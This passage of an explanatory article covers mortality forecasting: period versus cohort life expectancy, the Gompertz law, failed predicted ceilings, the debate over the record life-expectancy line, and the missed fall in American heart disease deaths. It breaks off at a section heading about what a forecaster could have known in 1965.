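# Using past death rates to forecast how long people will live when medicine may remove the causes of death

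## What death rates measure and what a forecast adds to them

Life expectancy is the average number of years that people of a given age have left to live. Statistical offices calculate it from records of deaths. Governments use it to set pension ages, and insurers use it to price annuities, which pay an income until the buyer dies. Most of the people whose lifespans matter here are still alive, so governments and insurers need forecasts of when they will die. Forecasters usually extrapolate, which means they measure how fast death rates fell in the past and assume that the fall will continue at that pace. But death rates fell because medicine, sanitation and better food removed particular causes of death, and each cause can be removed only once. Future medicine may also remove causes that have barely declined so far, and extrapolating past trends would not predict this.

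The life expectancies that newspapers quote contain no forecast of how death rates will change. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts life expectancy in the United States at 79.0 years. Subtracting 30 from that figure gives a 30-year-old 49 more years, and *Escape Velocity*, by the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), gives two reasons why this is too low. The first is that the 79.0 years takes into account deaths before age 30, which a 30-year-old has already survived. Excluding those deaths raises the remaining years to 50.3. The second and larger reason is that the official figure assumes the death rates of 2024 will never change. A 30-year-old who will turn 80 in 2074 is therefore assigned the same risk of dying at that age that 80-year-olds faced in 2024.

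### Period and cohort life expectancy

A death rate, or hazard, is the yearly risk of dying at a given age among those still alive at that age. A life table lists these risks for every year of age, along with the survival and life expectancy calculated from them. Arias and her co-authors start with an imaginary 100,000 newborns. In the first year 553 die, and the second year's risk applies to the 99,447 who remain. Repeating this for each year of age leaves 58,997 alive at 80 and 2,116 at 100. Together the 100,000 live 7,897,103 years, an average of 79.0 each. Because life expectancy is calculated entirely from the yearly risks, any disagreement about future life expectancy is a disagreement about future death rates.

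Period life expectancy is the average age at death of an imaginary group of people who face a single year's death rates throughout their lives. Cohort life expectancy is the average age at death of people born in a given year. Most people take "life expectancy" to mean the cohort figure, which has to be forecast while any of those people are still alive.

If the risk of death at every age falls by 1% a year from 2024, Americans who were 30 that year will face 82% of the risk at age 50 that 50-year-olds faced in 2024. At age 90, they will face 55% of the risk that 90-year-olds faced in 2024.

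| Age | Yearly risk in 2024 | Still alive if risks stay at 2024 levels | Yearly risk after falling 1% a year | Still alive if risks fall 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13% | 1,000 | 0.13% | 1,000 |
| 40 | 0.22% | 984 | 0.20% | 984 |
| 50 | 0.39% | 957 | 0.32% | 961 |
| 60 | 0.88% | 904 | 0.65% | 920 |
| 70 | 1.8% | 797 | 1.2% | 842 |
| 80 | 4.6% | 602 | 2.8% | 705 |
| 90 | 13.8% | 263 | 7.6% | 443 |
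| 100 | | 22 | | 132 |
| Average years left at 30 | | 50.3 | | about 55 |

A modest assumption therefore adds between four and five years, so the 30-year-old should expect to reach about 85 rather than 80. About nine-tenths of the added years come after age 70, which for this group means after 2064, so the forecast matters most in the decades we know least about.

Official projections give gaps of a similar size. The British Office for National Statistics uses the example of twins, Chloe and Jack, who were born in 2000 and are 26 in 2026. Chloe can expect to live another 58.0 years on period rates and 62.6 on cohort rates, while Jack can expect 54.3 and 59.2. The gap is wider for newborns because more of their lives lie in the future. Girls born in 2024 have a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2.

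Official statistics give people the period figure, even though they may want the cohort figure. A 2006 blog post on Econlib, an economics site, complained that this was "selling your longevity short". One reader replied that demographers do plenty of work on projections, but that comparisons between countries need numbers based on observable facts rather than a model. The Office for National Statistics defends its practice in much the same way. A period figure for a past year is objective, whereas a cohort figure nearly always involves somebody's judgement.

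The British projections show how much a forecast depends on judgement. The main projection assumes that death rates will fall in the long run by 1.1% a year up to the age of 90, and more slowly above that. The statisticians also publish a low variant, which assumes 0.5%, and a high variant, which assumes 1.9%. Girls born in 2024 would live an average of 87.1 years under the low variant and 94.0 under the high one, a difference of almost seven years. All three projections are based on the same records of past deaths. The high variant in the previous round assumed 1.5%, and the statisticians raised it to reflect continued uncertainty about future trends.

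### The Gompertz law

Adult death rates follow a surprisingly simple pattern. In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary who wanted a sounder way to price annuities, showed that the risk of death rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. The modern form of the law is

h(x) = a · exp(bx)

where h(x) is the death rate at age x, a sets the overall level and b sets how steeply the rate climbs. With b near 0.1, each birthday raises the risk by about 10%. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, or about seven years.

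Estimates of b vary somewhat. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits a value of about 0.085 to American men in 2010–2019, which means the risk of death doubles every eight years. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) reports that an earlier comparison also found a doubling time of about eight years after age 40, in populations as different as India in 1900 and Sweden in 1949. In the 2024 American table, b changes with age. The risk only triples between 30 and 50, which implies a b of about 0.06, but it rises more than sevenfold between 70 and 90, which implies 0.10. The seven-year doubling therefore fits well at the ages when most people die but poorly in early middle age.

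The law is useful to forecasters because, to a first approximation, a seems to have changed over history while b has stayed the same. Kirkwood gives the example of Australian prisoners of war in Japanese camps in 1945, who died at far higher rates than civilians in Australia, although the death rate climbed with age at the same pace in both groups. The demographer James Vaupel argued that b is the same in all human populations, past and present. This is not settled, because later work on historical cohorts found that b tended to be higher where mortality early in life had been lower.

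If b does stay fixed, a percentage fall in death rates translates directly into years. Suppose rates at all ages fall by a fraction r each year. After t years the death rate at age x is

a · exp(bx − rt) = a · exp(b(x − rt/b))

which is the rate that people rt/b years younger used to face. With r at 1% and b at 0.1, ten years of progress make 70-year-olds as safe as 69-year-olds were at the start. Life expectancy then rises by about one year per decade. The British projection behaves as this rule of thumb predicts: with a long-run decline of 1.1% a year, period life expectancy for women goes from 83.3 in 2024 to 88.3 in 2074. The formula also gives the risk that one person meets while growing older, which climbs by b − r a year and would stop climbing if r ever matched b, the condition that de Grey named escape velocity.

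The law fits badly at both ends of life and in youth. American children's risk of dying is 0.55% in their first year and about 0.01% at age 10, so it falls during years when the formula has it rising. Among American males, the risk at 22 is thirteen times the risk at 10, but then it rises only slowly for the rest of the twenties. *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics* attributes this hump, between roughly 10 and 35, to accidents and other external causes.

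Researchers disagree more about extreme old age. Death rates past 80 seem to climb more slowly than the law predicts, and Gompertz himself noticed that in his tables the yearly risk of death stayed near 25% from the age of 92. One explanation is that the frailest people die first and leave an unusually robust group behind, so the average risk levels off even though each survivor's own risk keeps rising. Another is that the data are wrong, as *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* argues. Which explanation is right hardly affects life expectancy in a table where 2% of newborns reach 100, but it would matter much more if death rates fell far enough for most people to reach that age.

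### Causes of death, and why old age is rarely one

We need to know what counts as a cause of death before we can ask whether medicine can remove it. A doctor, coroner or medical examiner records the chain of conditions that led to the death on the death certificate. From this, statistical offices select one underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. If a woman of 88 falls, breaks a hip, spends weeks in bed and dies of pneumonia, the underlying cause will normally be the fall.

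*Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,072,666 American deaths in that year. Heart disease accounted for 22.2% of them and cancer for 20.2%, and accidents were third at 6.4%. Old age is not among the ten leading causes. The international classification of diseases that statisticians use has a code for senility, but it is grouped with symptoms and ill-defined conditions, and the coding rules favour a specific disease if the death certificate names one. Certificates for very old people usually name one, because very old people tend to have several diseases.

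Cause-of-death tables have no line for ageing, but this is a record-keeping convention and doesn't show that ageing kills nobody. Ageing shows up in how steeply the death rate from each disease rises with age. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* treats it this way and estimates a separate Gompertz slope for each cause between the ages of 30 and 85. A drug that prevented heart attacks would lower the curve for one cause, while a drug that slowed ageing, if one existed, would presumably flatten the curves for many causes together.

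Demographers call causes of death competing risks because a person saved from one remains exposed to all the others. Curing cancer, which causes one-fifth of deaths, would therefore lengthen the average life by much less than one-fifth.

### Two opposite errors

An extrapolation can fail because it projects a decline whose source is used up, and childhood deaths are the clearest case. Between 1900 and 2024, American death rates fell by 2.83% a year under the age of 15 and by 0.77% a year at 65 and over, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the yearly review of the American public pension system's finances. Over 124 years, those rates compound to a drop of about 97% for children and 62% for the older group. The decline in child deaths raised life expectancy a great deal because each death avoided adds many decades of life. It cannot do so again,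 because 99.2% of newborns in the 2024 table already reach 15. If all of them did, life expectancy at birth would rise only from 79.0 to 79.6 years.

The death rate of children could keep falling by 2.83% a year for another century, but the decline would add less and less to life expectancy, and eventually almost nothing. A forecaster who extends the death rate at each age accounts for this automatically, while one who extends life expectancy itself assumes that gains at older ages will replace the shrinking gains from lower child mortality.

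The opposite error is to ignore a decline in death rates whose source does not yet exist. Reading a period life table as a prediction is the extreme case, because the table allows for no progress at all. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026) puts American period life expectancy in 1940 at 63.5 years and the life expectancy of people born that year at 73.2, so the period figure was almost ten years too low as a prediction. The survivors of that cohort are in their mid-eighties, so most of the 73.2 figure rests on recorded deaths and only a little on projection. A more careful forecaster in 1940 could have added the gains still to come from existing medicine. That would have narrowed the gap but left out every treatment not yet invented.

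Extrapolation is a compromise between these errors. Forecasters who extrapolate don't specify future treatments, but they assume in effect that new sources of decline in death rates will appear about as fast as the old ones are exhausted. Over the long run this has been roughly true in the United States, where the death rate adjusted for age and sex fell by an average of 1.00% a year between 1900 and 2024. But it fell rapidly in some periods and not at all in others, and since 1979 it has fallen by an average of 0.82% a year.

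The pension actuaries' central assumption is that death rates will fall by 0.73% a year from 2025 to 2100, with alternatives of 0.25% and 1.28%. They expect death rates to fall about half as fast as in the past for children, and by 0.69% a year for people over 65, which is close to the pace of the past century. The Social Security Administration acknowledges that demographers disagree about the figure for people over 65. Some think the slower progress at the oldest ages will end, while others expect biology, social conditions or limits on health spending to slow progress further.

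## Predicted ceilings on life expectancy and the straight line that passed them

Some of the forecasters who expected biology to slow progress also predicted the life expectancy at which progress would stop. In *Health and Wealth* (1928), Louis Dublin, chief statistician of the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company in New York, put the limit at 64.75 years for both men and women. American life expectancy was then about 57. Dublin started with the American life table, estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach, and calculated the life expectancy those rates would produce. He assumed that doctors would keep applying what they already knew and that nobody would make a radical discovery.

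Life expectancy for American women reached 65.1 years in 1933, and for the population as a whole it has been above Dublin's limit since 1944. Sulfa drugs and penicillin came into use in those years, but the limit was too low even without them, because women in New Zealand had passed it before Dublin published it. He had no figures for that country. *LIFE IS LONGEST*, a newspaper report of August 1927, gives the average age at death of women there as 65.

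Woodward and Blakely, in *The Healthy Country?* (2014), attribute New Zealanders' longer lives to healthy migrants, plentiful food, uncrowded housing, smaller families and land taken from the Māori. The record life expectancy figures leave out the Māori. Woodward and Blakely think medical services made little difference before the 1940s. Dublin's minimum death rates were therefore too high even given what was known in 1928.

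The same newspaper report included an extrapolation in which life expectancy rose from 61 years in 1930 to 72 in 1960. The actual American figure for 1960 was 69.7, about two years below the extrapolation and five years above Dublin's ceiling.

Dublin tried again in 1936 with the mathematician Alfred Lotka and raised the limit to 69.93 years, which women in Iceland passed in the early 1940s. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel describe two later attempts in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006). In 1947 Pascal Whelpton and his colleagues put the highest life expectancy that white men born in the United States could reach by 2000 at 72.1 years, which white American men passed in the late 1980s. In 1973 Tomas Frejka thought 77.5 years the most likely limit. *Steep Increase in Best-Practice Cohort Life Expectancy* (Shkolnikov, Jdanov and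 colleagues, 2011) fits a trend line to the record for women that crosses 77.5 in about 1970, so Frejka's limit was already out of date when he wrote it.

Official forecasters made a milder version of the same mistake. In 1997 the Japanese government forecast that life expectancy would be 82.95 years in 2050. By 2012 it was already 83.31, according to Vaupel and Rau (2013) in *Research versus Rhetoric*.

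A list like this can only contain failures, because a predicted ceiling is disproved once a population's life expectancy passes it but can never be proved right. The list is good evidence that forecasters set ceilings too close to the life expectancy of their own time, but much weaker evidence that no ceiling exists.

### The record line

*Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) plotted the highest national life expectancy for women in each year from 1840 to 2000. Oeppen and Vaupel reasoned that the rise in this record would slow as it neared a ceiling, but the points lay close to a straight line. The record rose from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to about 85 in Japan in 2000, or roughly a quarter of a year per year.

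If the line continued, record life expectancy would reach 100 in about 2060. Oeppen and Vaupel called this one reasonable scenario and proposed that governments base their forecasts on it. A country's forecasters would extend the record line and subtract the gap between the record and their own country. American women's life expectancy was ten years below the record in 1900, less than one year below it in 1950 and about five years below it in 2000. If the gap in 2070 were between one and ten years, their life expectancy would be between 92.5 and 101.5. The Social Security Administration at the time forecast 83.9 for that year.

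Even the lower figure is far above the official one. But the nine-year range comes entirely from uncertainty about the gap between US life expectancy and the record, so a forecaster who knew the future record exactly still couldn't narrow the range.

### One trend through a change of causes

It is hard to explain why the line is so straight, because the causes behind it changed. Before 1950 most of the gain came from lower death rates among infants, children and young adults, largely because fewer of them died of infections. Since then most of it has come from people over 65, who die mainly of chronic diseases, and the fall in deaths from heart disease contributed a great deal. In Sweden the risk of dying at 85 had barely changed before 1950. For women it then fell from about 17% to 7% in 2018, according to Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, in *Demographic perspectives on the rise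 of longevity* (2021).

If death rates had fallen at a steady percentage rate, life expectancy would not have risen in a straight line. Ronald Lee, a demographer at Berkeley, showed this in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency volume. For Swedish women at each age, he calculated the average yearly percentage decline in the death rate from 1861 to 1961, then simulated two centuries in which each rate fell by its average percentage every year. Life expectancy in the simulation rose fast at first and then slowed markedly, as fewer child deaths remained to prevent.

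The actual line stayed nearly straight because death rates at older ages began to fall faster at about the time when the gains from reducing childhood deaths were running out. This could be a coincidence, but Oeppen and Vaupel think it is more than that. They describe a rich, educated society whose many researchers and doctors take whatever opportunities they find to reduce deaths. As more people survive to old age, more of that effort goes into the diseases of old age. On this account, the line is straight because people keep moving on to the next problem, so it should also stay straight the next time the source of the gains changes.

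History offers only one test of this idea, the move from infections to chronic disease. Record life expectancy for women kept rising, but the pace fell by more than a quarter, from 0.32 years a year between 1885 and 1960 to 0.23 afterwards. Lee could not explain why the line had been straight, and concluded that he had no reason to expect it either to continue or to stop.

To keep record life expectancy rising along the same straight line, death rates in old age must now fall faster than they have in most countries. By a rule of thumb from the Gompertz law, a gain of 2.5 years per decade requires death rates to fall by about 2.5% a year. If the record rose from 87 years, reached by Japanese women in 2017, to 100, women of 80 would face the risk of death that women of 67 face today, which is nearly three-quarters lower. Since 1900, death rates among Americans over 65 have fallen at less than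 a third of the required pace on average. Vaupel and Rau report, however, that death rates among Japanese women aged 80 to 100 typically fell by at least 3.3% a year in the first years of this century. The required pace is therefore possible, but one country's best years are weak grounds for assuming it will last half a century.

### Objections to the line

The record is the highest life expectancy in any of many countries, and the leader keeps changing. In the data that Shkolnikov and colleagues use, Scandinavian countries held the record until 1919, New Zealand and Australia in the 1920s and 1930s, Scandinavian countries again from 1942 to 1981, and Japan from 1982. When progress slows in the leading country, another country can overtake it, so the slowdown doesn't appear in the record. Tommy Bengtsson, who edited the Swedish volume, suggests that leaders tend to fall back because they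 lose an advantage as their populations age. A country that catches up late has relatively few old people, who have survived harsh conditions and can each receive more care.

Changing leaders cannot be the whole explanation, because averages have also risen in a straight line. Lee cites Kevin White's finding that average life expectancy in 21 industrial countries rose by 0.21 years per year between 1955 and 1995, with no sign of slowing.

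A more damaging objection is that the line is made up of several segments with different slopes. Jacques Vallin and France Meslé argued this in 2009 after removing data they distrusted, including early Norwegian figures and those for New Zealand's small population of selected migrants. In *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?* (2021), Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues added another decade of data and found a third, flatter segment.

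| Period | Yearly rise in the record for women, in years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–2000 | 0.24 | Oeppen and Vaupel |
| 1870–1960 | 0.31 | Spijker and colleagues |
| 1960–2009 | 0.23 | Spijker and colleagues |
| 2009–2019 | 0.15 | Spijker and colleagues |

Vaupel and colleagues replied to Vallin and Meslé that the slope since 1960 matches the slope of the whole line since 1840. The two match only because slow progress in the mid-nineteenth century offsets the fast progress that followed. Lee fitted a curve to the original data and found that the yearly gain in life expectancy more than doubled between 1840 and about 1925, then declined substantially. After seeing a less heavily smoothed version, he was cautious about calling the record either straight or curved.

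The 2021 article by Vaupel and his co-authors argued that the trend had continued to the present. Permanyer, Trias-Llimós and Spijker replied in *Best-practice healthy life expectancy vs. life expectancy* (2021), where they calculated record life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 using estimates from the Global Burden of Disease Study. For women, the record rose by 0.19 years per year, clearly less than a quarter of a year. Their main concern was health, and they found that the record for years lived in good health rose even more slowly, by 0.15 years per year.

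For men, however, the same reply gives a rise of 0.24 years per year. Lee had found that the rise in men's record life expectancy slowed from 0.26 years per year in the first half of the twentieth century to 0.15 in the second. The two data sets differ, but together they suggest that a slowdown lasting decades can reverse. The recent slowdown among women also doesn't indicate that a ceiling is near. Even with the slope of 0.15, Spijker and his colleagues projected 99.4 years by 2100, compared with the about 108 years that Lee got from the original line.

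### Will most children born now reach 100?

In 2009 Vaupel, Roland Rau and two colleagues forecast that, if progress continued at its past pace, half of the children born in 2000 would still be alive at 104 in Japan, at 101 in the United States and at 100 in Britain. S. Jay Olshansky and Bruce Carnes, who had long argued that life expectancy was unlikely to go much beyond 85, attacked the forecast in *Zeno's paradox of immortality* (2013). Vaupel and Rau replied in the same issue of *Gerontology*.

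Olshansky and Carnes objected that the forecast assumed the future would repeat the past, even though chronic diseases had replaced infections as the main causes of death. They compared further progress to a runner who must keep accelerating up an ever steeper hill against a strengthening wind. The comparison reflects Olshansky's 2001 argument that once the gains from reducing childhood deaths are used up, each further year of life expectancy requires a larger reduction in mortality.

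Vaupel and Rau replied that they expected the sources of progress to change and had documented earlier changes themselves. Their forecast assumed no progress below age 50, so it did not depend on saving more children. As for the hill, they pointed to Japanese women, the longest-lived in the world, whose death rates in old age were still falling.

Lee's Swedish simulation supports Olshansky and Carnes's view that falling death rates add less and less to life expectancy, but only while many people die young. Once nearly all deaths occur in old age, the Gompertz rule of thumb applies and the gains stop shrinking. Rich countries are now close to that later stage, so an extra year of life expectancy need not keep getting harder to gain, although it is harder to gain than it was in 1900.

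Olshansky and Carnes also calculated how far the actual life expectancy of Americans born in 1900 had exceeded the period figure for that year. The gap was considerably smaller than the one Vaupel's side forecast for children born in 2000. Vaupel and Rau answered that the gap widens as life expectancy rises. Shkolnikov and colleagues support them, finding that in the record-holding countries it grew from 1.2 years for women born in 1870 to 10.3 for those born in 1950. The second figure is partly a forecast, though, because the women born in 1950 were only 58 when the data ended.

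Part of the dispute was over what the forecast meant. Olshansky and Carnes took it to imply life expectancies above 100. Vaupel and Rau pointed out that the age half of a group reaches is usually higher than the group's average age at death. In the 2024 American life table, for example, half of newborns live to about 83, while the average age at death is 79.0. Vaupel and Rau also complained that their critics had quoted the prediction without its condition that progress continue at the pace of the past two centuries.

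At 2024 death rates, 2% of American newborns would reach 100. If rates at every age fell by 1% a year throughout their lives, about a fifth would, and if rates fell by 2% a year, about half would. A forecaster who expects the American pace of the past century should therefore side with Olshansky and Carnes, and one who expects something closer to the Japanese pace should side with Vaupel and Rau.

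Vaupel later assumed slower gains. In a version of their article for actuaries, Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020) used 2 years per decade instead of 2.5. At that pace, half of the Japanese children born in 2000 would still live to 103, but half of the American children would live only to 97. Olshansky's 2024 estimate was far lower. According to press coverage quoted on Slashdot, it gave girls born recently in the longest-lived places a 5.3% chance of reaching 100. The children born in 2000 are 26 in 2026, and almost all of them are still alive, so it is too early to tell which forecast is closer.

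## The fall in heart disease deaths that forecasters missed

Few professional mortality forecasters foresaw the fall in heart disease deaths that helped keep record life expectancy rising after 1950. By the early 1960s, antibiotics had cut deaths from infection so far that little further gain was possible. Doctors had no cure for the diseases that now killed most people, and American death rates had hardly changed for ten years.

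### Fifteen flat years

In *The Change in Mortality Trend in the United States* (1964), Iwao Moriyama of the National Center for Health Statistics reported that the age-adjusted death rate had fallen from the start of the century until 1937, fallen faster from 1938 as sulfa drugs and antibiotics came into use, and stopped falling in about 1954. He calculated that over 300,000 fewer Americans would have died between 1956 and 1960 if the fast decline had continued. He concluded that errors in registering deaths or counting the population could not explain the change. Death rates in Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and several other countries had also levelled off or risen.

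Moriyama's explanation was that deaths from infections had already fallen so far that even another steep decline would barely lower the total. Most of the remaining deaths came from heart disease, cancer and accidents, and death rates from these were falling slowly or rising. He concluded that declines like those of the past could not be expected, and that any further ones would probably be modest.

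Moriyama wrote that the death rate in the United States had not reached its minimum, although Olshansky (1988), in *On Forecasting Mortality*, cites the report as evidence that people then thought a life expectancy of 70 was close to the upper bound. To estimate how far the rate could fall, Moriyama took the lowest death rate for each age and sex that any low-mortality country had recorded in 1959 or 1960. At those rates, 397,000 fewer Americans would have died in 1960, a reduction of nearly a quarter. He doubted that the United States would get near these levels soon, but its age-adjusted death rate fell by about that proportion over the next twenty years.

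He still held this view in 1967, when he told a meeting of actuaries that eliminating every infection would reduce total deaths by about 4%, and eliminating accidents by about 6% (Society of Actuaries, *Mortality Trends and Projections*, 1967). He saw no prospect of large reductions without a breakthrough against heart disease or cancer. He estimated that adding five years to the life expectancy of 1960 would require halving the death rates of everyone over 55, or cutting those of everyone younger by 80%. Americans gained those five years by 1985 through smaller reductions at all ages.

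Moriyama had a good reason to be cautious, because an earlier extrapolation had just proved too optimistic. In 1952 another government statistician, Harold Dorn, had projected death rates for 1960 and 1970 from the data for 1920 to 1948, which included the first decade of the new drugs. His figures for 1960 were fairly accurate, but by 1965 the actual death rates were still far above those he had projected for 1970.

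The official projections for Social Security became more pessimistic for the same reason. Robert Myers, its chief actuary, told the meeting how his office made them. In 1952 it extended the 1940–48 decline in death rates to 2000 and assumed no progress after that. In 1957 it divided deaths into ten groups of causes and assumed a percentage reduction for each. It used the same procedure in 1966 but assumed smaller reductions at almost all ages, because death rates had fallen less than expected. Pensioners who die sooner cost less, so the new projections made the system look better funded. The government proposed to spend a substantial part of the apparent surplus on higher benefits.

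### The turn

Death rates started to fall again in about 1968. The federal yearbook *Health, United States* gives the following annual deaths per 100,000 people. The first two rows are adjusted for age.

| | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, all ages | 181 | 178 | 148 | 96 | 65 | 61 |
| Heart disease, all ages | 589 | 559 | 493 | 412 | 322 | 258 |
| Heart disease, 55–64 | 808 | 738 | 652 | 494 | 367 | 261 |
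| Heart disease, 65–74 | 1,840 | 1,741 | 1,558 | 1,219 | 894 | 666 |
| Heart disease, 75–84 | 4,310 | 4,089 | 3,684 | 2,993 | 2,296 | 1,780 |
| Heart disease, 85 and over | 9,151 | 9,318 | 7,891 | 7,777 | 6,740 | 5,926 |

The death rate from heart disease fell by 5% in the 1950s, 16% in the 1970s and 22% in the 1980s. Stroke deaths fell earlier and faster, by 35% in the 1970s alone. Between 1970 and 2000, the risk of dying of heart disease fell by 60% for people aged 55 to 64 and by about half for those aged 75 to 84, but by only a quarter for those over 85. Some of the people over 85 who died of heart disease had presumably survived it earlier because of medical treatment.

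The official projections took about a decade to reflect the decline. According to Olshansky, the Social Security projections of 1974 and 1977 still relied heavily on the years before 1968, when death rates were flat, and the new decline was not extended into the future until the projections of the 1980s. The errors were largest for older women, whose life expectancy at 65 had risen almost without interruption since 1940. Each time, the actuaries assumed that the rise was about to slow, but women reached the level forecast for 2000 within a few years of publication.

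At a 1983 hearing, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Trends in U.S. Life Expectancy*, Senator John Chafee pointed out that the central Social Security projection had death rates falling by 37% over the next 80 years, although they had fallen by 67% over the previous 80. He suspected that the actuaries were underestimating the cost of pensions. If their most optimistic assumption about death rates proved right, there would be 15% more pensioners in 2020 than they were planning for.

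Chafee was right that the actuaries assumed too slow a fall in death rates, but the previous 80 years would have been a poor guide too. The actuaries' assumed fall of 37% over 80 years is a little under 0.6% a year, while the past fall of 67% is about 1.4% a year. Death rates have actually fallen by 0.82% a year since 1979, which is closer to the actuaries' assumption. The comparison is rough because the 67% probably gives more weight to young people, whose death rates had fallen most.

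### Treatment and prevention

The most detailed estimate of what caused the decline covers 1980 to 2000. Ford, Ajani and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*, studied deaths from blocked heart arteries among Americans aged 25 to 84. They calculated how many people would have died in 2000 if 1980 death rates had still applied. The actual number was 341,745 lower, and they tried to divide these avoided deaths among possible causes of the decline.

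The model multiplied the number of patients who received each treatment by the reduction in the risk of death that clinical trials had found. It also multiplied the change in each risk factor across the population, such as cholesterol or blood pressure, by an estimate of how strongly that factor affects deaths. Treatments accounted for about 47% of the avoided deaths and changes in risk factors for about 44%, while the remaining 9% was unexplained.

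| Cause | Share of avoided deaths |
|---|---|
| Drugs and rehabilitation after a heart attack or heart surgery | 11% |
| Emergency treatment of heart attacks and unstable angina | 10% |
| Treatment of heart failure | 9% |
| Surgery or angioplasty for chronic angina | 5% |
| Other treatments, including drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol | 12% |
| Lower cholesterol in the population | 24% |
| Lower blood pressure in the population | 20% |
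| Less smoking | 12% |
| More physical activity | 5% |
| Higher body weight | −8% |
| More diabetes | −10% |

No single item accounts for even a quarter of the decline. Moriyama had said that large reductions would require a major breakthrough, but the decline came from a dozen moderate improvements, several of which had little to do with hospitals. Forecasters who wait for one decisive discovery will tend to overlook many small improvements whose combined effect is large.

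The percentages are less certain than they look because they assume that treatments worked about as well in ordinary patients as in trials, and because the model adds up effects that overlap in real people. They also start in 1980, twelve years after the decline began, so they cannot explain why it started. The National Research Council's *Mortality* (2000), a chapter in a review of world population forecasts, attributes the fall in cardiovascular deaths to better diagnosis and drugs, reinforced by changes in behaviour, especially less smoking. But Ford and his colleagues' estimates suggest that prevention contributed about as much as treatment.

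### Cigarettes as advance notice

Smoking differs from the other causes because much of its effect appears decades later. Lung cancer typically follows twenty or more years of smoking, so forecasters can use how much today's 40-year-olds have smoked to help predict their death rates at 65.

At the 1967 meeting, the actuary L. Jefferson Stulce complained that the panel had discussed influences on death rates for over two hours without mentioning cigarettes. He described a study that had used a computer to pair smokers with non-smokers who were alike in a dozen other respects. More than twice as many of the smokers had died. The difference was large enough to reverse others, such as the one between education levels. College graduates usually outlived people who had left school early, but graduates who smoked died at higher rates than early leavers who didn't smoke.

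Stulce then used smoking histories to forecast women's death rates. Most American women over 55 who smoked had started after the age of 30. Among smokers under 50, the most common starting age was 15 to 19. The younger women also smoked more cigarettes and inhaled more deeply. By their sixties they would have smoked for forty years or more, compared with twenty or twenty-five for women of that age in 1967. Stulce warned that the decline in women's death rates might therefore reverse.

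In its early projections, Myers's office assumed that the gap between men's and women's death rates would narrow, but it widened. In 1966 the actuaries began assuming that it would keep widening. Women's life expectancy was nearly eight years above men's in the 1970s, but only about five years above by 2010. Women's death rate from lung cancer rose until the late 1990s, as their smoking histories implied. Their overall death rate did not rise, because the decline in heart disease outweighed the damage from smoking. Men also gained more than women from that decline, so smoking explains only part of the narrowing.

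As Stulce recognized, the main difficulty was that a forecaster also had to guess how acceptable smoking would be in the future. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 23% in 2000. The risk of a heart attack starts to fall soon after a person quits, so this decline saved lives within years rather than decades. A forecaster in 1965 could have used smoking histories to estimate how much lung cancer to expect among women, but not to predict how many smokers would quit.

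### Europe's forecasts

European forecasters made similar errors and took longer to correct them. *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy* (Keilman, 2018) compares successive official forecasts for Norway. In 1993 the national statistical agency forecast that men's life expectancy would be 79 years in 2050. By 2018 men's life expectancy was already 81, and the agency had raised its 2050 forecast to 87. Its 2050 forecast for women rose from 84.5 to 89.

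Keilman also looked at forecasts of men's life expectancy in 2000 by agencies in Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Forecasts from the early 1970s put it at 70 to 72 years, and those from the late 1990s put it at about 76. The early forecasts were therefore four to six years too low, even though they were made less than three decades ahead.

Like the Americans, these forecasters relied on data from the 1950s and early 1960s, when men's life expectancy in particular had barely risen. Many also assumed a ceiling on life expectancy. Norway's 1990 forecast held death rates constant after 2010, and a Danish forecast as late as 1997 held them constant after 2012. French forecasters used a ceiling until 1986. Keilman borrows the term "assumption drag" from the political scientist William Ascher, who noticed in the 1970s that forecasters give too much weight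 to the most recent data and too little to the long-term trend.

A claim about Britain is harder to verify. *Perverse Incentives and Underestimations of Future Longevity*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for medical treatment of ageing, quotes a passage about a British projection made in 1981. According to the passage, the national statistical office expected men's life expectancy to reach 74 by 2031, but it reached 74 in 1994, 37 years early. The passage does not cite the projection, and the office it names dates only from 1996. The Government Actuary's Department made the national projections in 1981. The natural place to check the number is *Fifty years of United Kingdom population projections*, an official review to which the Office for National Statistics refers readers. The claim fits the pattern that Keilman found, but without an official source it is weaker evidence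 than his Norwegian figures.

Reliance on recent data explains the mistakes of both Myers's office and Dorn without any political pressure. According to the quoted passage, politicians press statisticians for low forecasts so that pensions look affordable. Governments do benefit from such forecasts, as the American surplus of 1966 shows. But Myers's office had lowered its assumptions after a decade in which death rates had stopped falling, and Dorn's error in 1952 was in the opposite direction.

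Past forecasts that were too low are a reason to raise the next one, but they don't show by how much, so forecasters can overshoot. The same passage reports that in 2002 British forecasters expected men's life expectancy to be 81 years in 2031, and that forecasters later expected it to pass 81 by 2019. It is still below 81 in 2026, because progress slowed after 2010. Keilman extends the trend in Norway's repeated upward revisions to get 97 years for men in 2050, and thinks the truth will probably be closer to 97 than to 87. Life expectancy would then have to exceed 92, the midpoint, which means gaining about 3.4 years per decade from 2018. Even the record life expectancy for women rose by only 2.5 years per decade over the long run.

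### What a forecaster could have known in 1965

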